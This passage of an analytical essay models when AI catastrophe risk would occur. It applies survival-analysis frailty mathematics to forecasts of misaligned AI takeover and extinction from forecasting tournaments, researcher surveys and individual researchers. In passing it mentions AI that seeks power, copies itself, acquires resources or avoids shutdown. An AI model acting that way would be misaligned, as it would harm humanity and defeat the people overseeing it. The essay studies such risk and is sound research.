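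Ana and Ben still disagree, and their disagreement has practical consequences. If safety research is what ends the danger in Ben's model, and all such research stopped on the day of arrival, his estimate of the risk within twenty years would rise from 9.8% to 33%, while Ana's wouldn't change. If somebody could examine the systems perfectly on the day they arrived, Ana would learn whether humanity was doomed or safe, but Ben would learn nothing, since he thinks all such systems start out equally dangerous.

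Not every intervention separates them. If people dismantled all the systems after exactly five years, both would put the total risk at 6.3%.

### The same problem in survival analysis

Frank Proschan showed in 1963 that if the machines in a group have constant but different failure rates, the group's failure rate declines over time. The machines most likely to fail drop out early and leave the more reliable ones behind.

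Demographers have the same difficulty with people. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, called a person's unobserved susceptibility *frailty*. In a common version of the model, frailty is a number that multiplies a person's hazard and varies from one person to the next according to a gamma distribution. If every individual hazard is constant, with an average of λ and a standard deviation equal to that average, the hazard among the survivors after u years is

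λ / (1 + λu)

With λ at 2% a year, this falls to 1% after fifty years, although no individual has become any safer.

A forecast of AI catastrophe concerns only one world, so the "individuals" are the different ways that world might turn out, but the mathematics is the same. A forecaster who is sure that the hazard after arrival is constant, but unsure how large it is, should publish a hazard that declines over time. A reader could easily mistake the decline for optimism about safety research.

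Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of former prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. This might mean that each of them gradually reforms, or that some were never going to reoffend and others always were. In one calculation, 80% of a group have a hazard of 6% a year and 20% have a hazard of 1%. The observed hazard for the group falls from 5% to 1.4% over 75 years.

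The observed hazard can fall while the true danger is getting worse. Suppose that 5% of a group are immune and the hazard for everyone else rises steadily by 0.2 percentage points a year. The observed hazard peaks at about 6.4% after 44 years. After 75 years it is only about 1%, even though the hazard for anyone who isn't immune has reached 15%. Someone who forecasts that the hazard will peak and then decline may therefore still believe that any remaining dangerous systems will be more dangerous than ever.

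Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis*, states that the observed hazard is an average of the individual hazards among those who have survived so far. If individuals differ in ways nobody can observe, and their survival curves meet a mild condition on how they vary, infinitely many different mixtures produce exactly the same survival curve. More data or a more flexible model doesn't help, because averaging the individual curves removes the information needed to tell the mixtures apart.

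Putter and Andersen describe a medical case much like the disagreement between Ana and Ben. They studied 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received a bone marrow transplant, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without a relapse. A cure model, which like Ana's view includes an immune group, gave estimated cure rates of 87% for patients over 30 and 84% for younger ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggested that older patients were if anything more likely to be cured. When Putter and Andersen treated death as a competing event, much as Ben treats the end of the danger, they found that older patients were much more likely to die before they could relapse, which is a more plausible explanation.

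The doctors could settle this because they had recorded the deaths as well as the relapses. The equivalent for AI is to find out the forecaster's probability that the danger has ended, as well as their probability of a catastrophe.

But additional information helps only if we know how it relates to the outcome. Putter and Andersen construct two models of the same two groups of patients. In one, belonging to the second group doubles the odds of a cure, and in the other it halves them. A doctor would observe the same hazards in both. To choose between the models, we have to assume something about how group membership affects the patients who aren't cured. Similarly, if a forecaster gives a lower risk of catastrophe by 2100 when AI arrives later, we still have to decide whether they expect catastrophe to be less likely overall or to take longer to happen.

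### What to ask a forecaster

Asking forecasters a few more questions would make most of this inference unnecessary. Freitas-Groff (2023) comes close to the right set of questions in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He notes that some risks make more sense per year and others per event, so he considers three probabilities: that superhuman AI causes human extinction within ten years of its invention, within fifty years, and ever. Adding a one-year figure would help show the risk of sudden catastrophe.

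Two more questions would separate Ana from Ben. How likely is it that the systems are still dangerous a year after arrival, if there has been no catastrophe by then? And what would the risk be if all safety work stopped on the day of arrival? The table shows how four consistent forecasters would answer.

| Question | Step risk of 10% | Constant hazard of 0.16% a year | Ben: danger that ends | Ana: one arrival in ten is dangerous |
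|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe within 1 year of arrival? | 10% | 0.16% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Within 10 years? | 10% | 1.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Within 50 years? | 10% | 7.7% | 10% | 10% |
| Ever? | 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Still dangerous after a year without catastrophe? | 0% | 100% | 83% | 8% |
| Catastrophe within 20 years if safety work stops at arrival? | 10% | 3.1% | 33% | 9.8% |

The forecaster should first say which capability counts as arrival, and whether a system with that capability could cause the catastrophe or only a later system could. They should also define the catastrophe, since lost control and extinction can be decades apart. Answering the questions twice, once for arrival in 2030 and once for arrival in 2045, would show whether p or the delay depends on the date.

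One could also ask forecasters how the risk would change if developers stopped building stronger systems the day after arrival but kept using the ones they had. Their answers would show how much of the danger they attribute to creating new systems and how much to having them around, a split that Gan had to assume.

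## What the forecasting tournaments imply

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chance of various global disasters. Over four stages, they wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts. They could win prizes for persuading others, but neither group persuaded the other much, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). All the forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to how dangerous AI looks today, but they are useful here because the tournament asked about the risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

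One question was about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Another was about AI causing human extinction or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table shows the medians that Hadshar reports for the superforecasters and for the roughly 30 experts who specialised in AI. The last two columns show the average yearly growth in cumulative risk.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per year, 2030–2050 | Per year, 2050–2100 |
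|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.23% | 0.14% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.054% | 0.038% |

The forecasts imply that the annual risk of catastrophe falls after 2050, by about a fifth according to the superforecasters and two fifths according to the AI experts. Under a constant hazard, it would still be rising unless the forecasters were nearly certain that advanced AI would arrive before 2050. But the superforecasters' estimates imply that the annual risk of extinction rises almost fivefold.

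Their forecasts of other disasters help in judging these changes. For extinction from non-human causes such as asteroids, the superforecasters gave 0.0004%, 0.0014% and 0.0043% by the three dates. That is a roughly constant 0.00005% or 0.00006% a year, as it should be for a state risk, so they evidently paid attention to the dates. Nuclear weapons are also a state risk, and they already exist. Yet the superforecasters' answers imply that the annual risk of a nuclear catastrophe falls by about a third after 2050, while the annual risk of extinction from nuclear weapons nearly triples. General expectations about the rest of the century can evidently produce changes of this size, even if no new technology arrives.

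The fall in annual risk after 2050 also disappears among the participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts. The organisers rewarded these predictions because nobody could check forecasts for 2050 or 2100 during the tournament. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the implied annual risk of an AI catastrophe rises slightly after 2050, from 0.023% to 0.027%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, it doubles, but that group had only five members.

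The very small numbers deserve little trust. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages, according to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, but nobody had measured it in that group.

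### Dividing the risk by the chance of AGI

The tournament also asked how likely Nick Bostrom was to affirm that AGI exists by each of the three dates. The superforecasters' medians were 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%, and the AI experts' were 9%, 46% and 87% (Hadshar, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Dividing the risk of catastrophe by these probabilities gives 1.0%, 3.6% and 2.8% for the superforecasters and 3.9%, 10.9% and 13.8% for the AI experts.

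A step risk without a lag would leave the ratio unchanged, while a constant hazard would roughly triple it between 2050 and 2100. The next table makes the same comparison in terms of risk. It uses straight lines between the AGI medians and scales each kind of risk to match the published forecast for 2100.

| Forecast for 2050 | Published median | Step risk | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.73% | 0.58% | 0.18% |
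| Catastrophe, AI experts | 5% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

Step risk fits better in three of the four rows. For the AI experts, adding a lag improves the fit further. A step risk of about 15% per arrival, with catastrophe six years later, gives 0.33% by 2030, 5.1% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, almost exactly the experts' medians for catastrophe. A dangerous period lasting a few years on average would fit nearly as well.

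The superforecasters' extinction forecast fits a constant hazard instead, but it has another plausible explanation. Some teams in the tournament argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. A forecaster who accepts this might think that extinction requires a much more capable AI than a catastrophe does, or takes much longer. Extinction would then lag behind AGI even if the risk were a step risk.

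This is fairly weak evidence for step risk. Fewer than half of the superforecasters answered the AGI question, and only five AI experts did, so the two medians in each ratio come from different groups of people. The ratio may therefore not match what any one forecaster believes, as in the earlier example of forecasters A, B and C.

### Other definitions of arrival

The ratios change with the arrival question, but not always in the same direction. The tournament's forecasters also predicted when a single "advanced AI" system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 (90% interval 2035 to 2120), and the AI experts' was 2046 (2029 to 2100). 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that the superforecasters gave such a system a 25% chance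 of arriving by 2048.

Two further arrival curves come from models by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the research organisation Epoch of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Hadshar put the superforecasters' predictions about computing costs and spending into Cotra's model, which gave about a 20% chance that the necessary computing power would be attainable by 2050, and 61% by 2100. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* did something similar with Epoch's model and got 38% by 2050 and 66% by 2100 for the superforecasters, and 49% and 74% for the experts.

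| Arrival question | Superforecasters, 2050 | Superforecasters, 2100 | Experts, 2050 | Experts, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 3.6% | 2.8% | 10.9% | 13.8% |
| Advanced AI (straight lines between dates) | 2.5% | 2.7% | 9.4% | 12.6% |
| Cotra's model | 3.7% | 3.5% | – | – |
| Epoch's model | 1.9% | 3.2% | 10.2% | 16.2% |

The superforecasters' ratio falls slightly in two rows, rises slightly in one and rises by two thirds in the last. None of the ratios comes close to tripling. With these arrival curves, a constant hazard describes the catastrophe forecasts poorly, whichever question defines arrival. But the two models use only some of the participants' predictions, and their output isn't what the participants believed about arrival.

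A survey at the end of the tournament casts more serious doubt on the arrival curves. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world to a comparable extent. The superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of this by 2070, and the AI experts 20%. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' earlier medians for Bostrom's AGI gives 42% by 2070. Their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by then, interpolated in the same way, is about 1.3%. The ratio of catastrophe risk to the chance of AGI is therefore 3% with Bostrom's definition and 10% with the survey's. The survey covered only one date, so it doesn't show whether the 10% ratio would rise or stay flat over time.

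Some of the survey answers contradict each other. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The AI experts gave 15% and 5%. An event can't be more likely by an earlier date than by a later one. Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views "appear inconsistent". This is a good reason not to read much into small differences between dates.

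### If AGI arrives by 2070

The same survey asked how likely human extinction would be by 2100 and by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' medians were 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the AI experts' were 6% and 7%. Earlier, in the tournament, the same superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the same experts had put it at 2%. Assuming AGI by 2070 therefore more than quadrupled the superforecasters' figure for 2100 and tripled the experts'.

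These answers make a better test than the unconditional forecasts because they assume AGI arrives by 2070. Suppose it arrives in 2050 and carries a constant hazard. By 2200 it will have existed for three times as long as by 2100, so a 1% risk by 2100 becomes 3% by 2200, which matches the superforecasters' answer. A 6% risk by 2100 would become 17% by 2200, far above the experts' 7%. On this evidence, the superforecasters see AGI as a lasting danger, while the experts expect most of the danger to come within a few decades of its arrival.

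However, the question asked about human extinction without specifying that AI had to cause it. The superforecasters' unconditional estimate of extinction from all causes by 2100 was also 1%. If they took the later question literally, AGI may have made little difference to their estimate, and the growth to 3% could partly reflect other dangers. Those dangers probably don't explain all of the growth, because the superforecasters' separate forecasts for nuclear weapons, pathogens and non-human causes add up to only about 0.09% by 2100. Another two percentage points in the following century would be a lot to attribute to these causes.

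The conditional answers also fit the survey's definition of AGI better than they fit Bostrom's. Under the survey's definition, a 13% chance of AGI multiplied by a 1% risk gives 0.13%, which is low enough for the total of 0.225% to include risk from AGI that arrives later. Under Bostrom's definition, a 42% chance gives 0.42%, which is already more than the total. Multiplying medians is only a rough check, but it suggests that the superforecasters were thinking of a rarer and more powerful kind of AI when they answered the conditional question.

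### Sceptics and concerned experts over a thousand years

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were experts. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy or population stays tiny for at least a million years.

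Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century, and they disagreed almost entirely about what would happen afterwards. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its arrival estimate gives about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

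The gap nearly closed when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included milder outcomes. These were the loss of half the world's population because of misaligned AI, and very low human well-being because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that at least one of the bad outcomes would happen, and the concerned group gave 40%. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

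The longer period can't fully explain the agreement, because the list of outcomes grew at the same time. If powerful AI arrives in 2060 and the sceptics' 30% comes from a constant hazard over the rest of the thousand years, the hazard is about 0.04% a year, which gives 1.5% by 2100. This is compatible with their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe if fewer than one in ten of the bad outcomes is that severe, or if the hazard starts low and grows.

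A very late step would also explain the sceptics' answers. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Someone who thinks the danger comes with that displacement, and expects it four centuries from now, will give a tiny risk by 2100 and a large one over a thousand years. The sceptics' forecasts look like state risk if AI "arrives" when it outperforms people at most work, but might be step risk if it arrives when it displaces them as the main force.

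The forecasters' reasons don't make clear which risk curve they had in mind. Many sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and some thought that killing everyone would stay difficult even for a very advanced AI. These views could imply either a low hazard over a long time or a threshold far in the future. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and thought that humanity's prospects would be grim as soon as AI was much more capable than people. This view is close to a step risk with some delay.

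Events before 2030 will not do much to resolve the disagreement. One of the best questions the participants found for resolving it was whether independent evaluators would show by then that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 23-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about one point.

### Newer forecasts from the expert panel

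In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when AGI will arrive, from a survey in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

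The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it happens by then, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives a rough arrival curve of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The panel's superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Their chance of AGI by 2047 is therefore about 40%, roughly double what the 2022 superforecasters gave for 2050 on the question about Bostrom.

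In the next survey, in May and June 2026, the panel forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. It did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

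| AI progress by 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario is the most informative dated forecast in any of these projects, because it assumes that AI that capable has already arrived by 2030. A step risk with a short lag would give almost the same figure for 2050 as for 2100, but the experts' figure doubles. The experts don't seem to believe in a constant hazard either, since their forecasts imply an average of about 0.21% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.11% a year after that. At the earlier rate, the risk by 2100 would be about 14%.

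One model that fits has a 1% risk by 2030 and then a dangerous period lasting about 48 years on average, for a total risk of about 13%. With three forecasts and three adjustable numbers, a good fit is not evidence for the model, and a slowly declining hazard would fit as well. A very long lag, or a later and more dangerous capability, could also explain the growth. If the medians reflect how individual experts think, they rule out the possibility that nearly all the danger comes when AI first matches the best humans.

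Different arrival dates alone don't explain the gap between the experts' estimates for the two scenarios. If dangerous AI arrived in 2030 in the rapid world and 2060 in the slow one, people would be exposed for 70 years by 2100 in the first case and 40 in the second. Under a constant hazard, the risk would then differ by less than a factor of two, but the experts' estimates differ by a factor of five. They may think AI is much less likely to become dangerous at all in the slow world, or that a fast arrival makes each system more dangerous. Participants with very different levels of concern agreed in their written comments that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

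Combining the two rows into one overall forecast would require the probability of each scenario, which the panel's earlier figures don't directly give. In an earlier survey, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The institute at first described their answers as probabilities of rapid progress. Titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that these are different quantities, even for a perfectly rational forecaster. If someone is 60% sure that progress will be rapid and expects everyone to agree afterwards on whether it was, the most likely share of votes for "rapid" is 100%. The institute has since corrected its wording.

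The panel expects smaller disasters much sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. The experts' figures therefore imply about a 31% chance by 2035, compared with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. So the experts think AI can do serious damage before it reaches AGI, and some may also think a catastrophe requires less than AGI. For those experts, a ratio that uses AGI as the arrival would be misleading.

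### How the 2022 forecasts have fared

The 2022 participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. Language models also beat most expectations on three benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Across the four outcomes, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the AI experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The superforecasters were also wrong about the growth of computing power for training AI, according to 80,000 Hours.

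These errors are a strong reason to doubt the arrival curve behind the superforecasters' ratios, especially their 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030. They don't show that the AI experts were right about the risk. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, and the more accurate participants did not give consistently higher or lower risks for 2100.

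If the superforecasters now adopted the 2026 panel's arrival curve and changed nothing else, a step risk of 2.8% per arrival would give 1.1% by 2050 and 2.3% by 2100, close to the original 2.13% for 2100. A constant hazard matched to the same original figure would give 0.4% by 2050 and 3.0% by 2100. Asking the same people the 2022 questions again would therefore be a useful test, provided they also reported any change in how dangerous they think each arrival would be.

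## What surveys and individual forecasts imply

Most published estimates of AI risk are single numbers, and many aren't tied to a date. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists several under the label "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy gives 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10–25% and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton 10–20%. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society.

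If the speaker means "ever", an undated figure gives the height at which the cumulative risk curve levels off, but not its shape. The 8% in the running example is consistent with both a pure step and a danger that lasts fifty years on average. Many speakers probably have an unstated horizon in mind, such as their own lifetime, in which case the figure doesn't give the final height either.

A low p(doom) estimate with no time limit counts against a constant hazard that never ends. Under such a hazard, catastrophe is eventually certain once dangerous AI arrives, so p(doom) equals the chance that dangerous AI ever arrives. Musk's 20% would fit only if he saw an 80% chance that it never will. Yampolskiy's 99.99% fits an endless hazard as well as it fits a step with p close to 1.

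A forecast with a near date has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show how much risk comes later. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). With the arrival dates of the running example, a step risk of 12.5% per arrival gives 10% by year 10 and stays there. With the same dates, an endless hazard of 2.7% a year also gives 10% by year 10, but it reaches 66% by year 70. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance, with no date, that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, and this estimate could lie on the same curve as Hubinger's.

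Some dated forecasts give probabilities too high to be consistent with a low hazard rate. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Even if dangerous AI existed today, the hazard rate would have to average 0.4 a year to produce that figure. Williams must therefore expect dangerous AI to arrive soon and cause a catastrophe quickly, at least in a world without regulation.

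NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Hinton sees a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans, potentially within a decade. Taken literally alongside his undated estimate of 10–20%, this puts at least half of his total risk in the next ten years. With the running example's arrival dates, the danger would then have to last about six years or less on average. But Hinton calls such estimates "just making a wild guess", so he probably didn't intend this much precision.

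### Does a 100-year limit lower the answer?

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected 2,778 responses. They asked respondents for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". To test whether a time limit affects the answers, they randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question, which differed in the cause and the time limit.

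| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26% |

The limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −0.3 to 3.9). With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a difference in means at least that large about 9% of the time.

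Suppose that whenever AI brings a lasting danger, the danger begins in 2047, the year by which these researchers gave a 50% chance of *high-level machine intelligence*. This means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That leaves 76 years before the 100-year period ends. If the undated mean is 16.2%, the 100-year mean should be 14.4% when the danger lasts 35 years on average, 12.7% when it lasts 50 years and 8.6% when it lasts 100 years. The survey results fit an average of 35 or 50 years but are hard to reconcile with 100.

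The survey figures also fit a pure step risk. If 11% of the probability of high-level machine intelligence arriving fell after 2123, a step risk would produce the whole reduction. A step that came long after the arrival could also produce it. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60% within thirty years. If the danger comes only with that stronger AI, and the chance of its arriving continues at about 3% a year, roughly a tenth of the eventual risk would again fall after 2123.

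These calculations assume respondents had a consistent arrival date in mind, which is doubtful. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date was 2116 instead of 2047. If the danger came with that event, even a pure step would put only about half the risk within 100 years, and the 100-year mean should have been around 8%.

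AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups differed only by chance, apart from anyone who skipped the question. Wording is a more serious problem. Catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI are a subset of those caused by AI advances, so the version about control should get the lower answer. Its mean was 3.2 points higher, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If a narrower question can raise the mean by that much, a 1.8-point reduction is poor evidence about the timing of the risk. The lack of a larger reduction is also poor evidence for a step, because respondents may have ignored the time limit or already had the next century in mind when they answered without one.

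Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes. The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction was 9%. This estimates the risk per arrival, so it should be at least as high as the unconditional risk, unless weaker AI can cause the catastrophe. But it was little more than half the unconditional estimate of 16.2%. Two quite different values of p can therefore be derived from this survey, though largely the same people answered both questions.

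Differences between respondents matter much more when they aren't randomly assigned. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard University audience answered a slightly altered version of the undated question. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers.

### The newest AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The mean for the undated question was 18.3% and the median had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The mean across all three versions of the question was 18.2%, from 1,489 people, so the 100-year and control versions together must also have averaged about 18%. Either the time limit again made little difference,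 or higher answers to the control version offset lower answers to the 100-year version.

The three latest editions also allow a rough test of whether p depends on the arrival date, because an earlier arrival alone doesn't change the long-run risk.

| Survey | 50% date for high-level machine intelligence | Mean undated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18.3% |

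If p fell by 2% for each year that arrival came later, as on McAleese's exponential curve, the thirteen-year shift toward earlier arrival between 2022 and 2023 should have raised the mean to about 20%. The mean hardly moved, but only 149 people answered this question in 2022, so the margin of error is about four points. The five-year shift in the following survey should have raised the mean from 16.2% to 17.9%, close to the actual 18.3%. The first comparison is slight evidence against a falling p. The second is consistent with it, but people might also have become more worried for reasons unrelated to timing.

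### Samotsvety's forecasts for 2100

Eleven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) gave a combined 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100. This assumes no catastrophe happens before the arrival of "APS-AI", Joe Carlsmith's term for highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation. They also gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100. If AGI arrives by 2070, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, at any date, at 38%.

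That last figure rules out a hazard that never ends, which would make it 100%. To test shorter dangers, we can interpolate linearly between the group's AGI probabilities and apply the same 38% risk whatever year AGI arrives. The risk by 2100 is then 28% for a pure step, 25% for a danger that lasts ten years on average, and 15% for one that lasts fifty. So the group's forecasts fit a fairly short danger best.

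The difference between 28% and 25% is too small to show a delay. The 38% covers every existential catastrophe from AI, while the 25% covers only misaligned takeover. The forecasters may also have expected AGI to be less dangerous if it came after 2070. Their answers ranged from 3% to 91.5% for takeover by 2100 and from 4% to 98% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070.

In an earlier discussion, almost all of them had put the probability of AI disempowering humanity by 2070 at 5% or more, and many at 10% or more. These minimums don't help much in choosing between the three models above, which give 20%, 17% and 8% by 2070, all above 5%.

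Lifland, who collected the forecasts, gave enough figures of his own to check a pure step against one person's views. He put takeover by 2100 at 35% and the arrival of transformative AI by then at 80%. In his forum thread from the same year, his undated risk was about 50%, with p at 45% for late arrivals. If the risk were a pure step, arrivals after 2100 would contribute at most 20% × 45% = 9 percentage points, leaving at least 41% by 2100. The six-point gap between that and his 35% could come from a delay after arrival, but it could equally come from catastrophes other than takeover, which Lifland also took seriously.

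### Carlsmith's estimate for 2070

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith divided the path to AI catastrophe into several steps, estimated the chance of each and multiplied them to get a risk of about 5% by 2070. He raised this to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report.

The "steps" here are conditions that must all hold, and the product of their probabilities is the cumulative risk by one date, so the method doesn't make the result a step risk. The result is consistent with any delay function except those in which catastrophe always comes after 2070. With the running example's arrival dates, a 5% risk by year 49 fits two curves equally well: a step risk of 6.25% per arrival, which puts all 5% in the first ten years, and a constant hazard of about 0.15% a year, which puts only 0.6% in those years.

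The later increase in Carlsmith's estimate also doesn't show which assumption he made. His estimate is a product of probabilities, so it would double if advanced AI became twice as likely to arrive by 2070 or if alignment looked twice as likely to fail. We would need his old and new probabilities for every condition to know whether he had changed his view of the timing.

The estimate is also narrower than most p(doom) figures because it covers only power-seeking AI. Carlsmith told a reader of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that he might add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that didn't meet all his conditions. That would increase a 5% estimate proportionally by 20–40%, which is more than the effect of the time limit in the AI Impacts survey.

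### Christiano's ten years after powerful AI

In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated the risk over the ten years after humanity builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that period, and a 20% chance that most humans would die in it.

Each of these figures is a value of G(10) for a different event. The 46% is consistent with either an immediate step or a constant hazard of 6.2% a year, which would reach 95% within fifty years if it never ended. The 20% is consistent with a hazard of 2.2% a year, which would reach 67% over the same period. We couldn't choose between a step and a constant hazard from these figures alone.

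Christiano put the total probability of an AI takeover at 22%, and added in a comment that he thought almost all of it fell within ten years of building powerful AI. That rules out a risk that continues indefinitely. If "almost all" means at least 90% and the danger ends at a constant rate, it lasts at most a little over four years on average. He cautioned that his views weren't precise enough for such fine distinctions, and that his 50% on one day might be 33% or 66% on another.

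Some of the takeover risk in Christiano's forecast comes before powerful AI. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* divides the 22% into 15% for AI that humans build and 7% for later AI that AI builds. The 15% includes any takeover before human cognitive labour is basically obsolete. A delay function that starts at powerful AI would leave out these cases, so F would have to refer to a weaker system.

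Christiano's figures contain no calendar dates, so drawing a yearly curve from them would also require his forecast of the arrival date. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This could mean he expects an earlier arrival, a higher p, or both.

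### Can the safety leaders' answers be joined?

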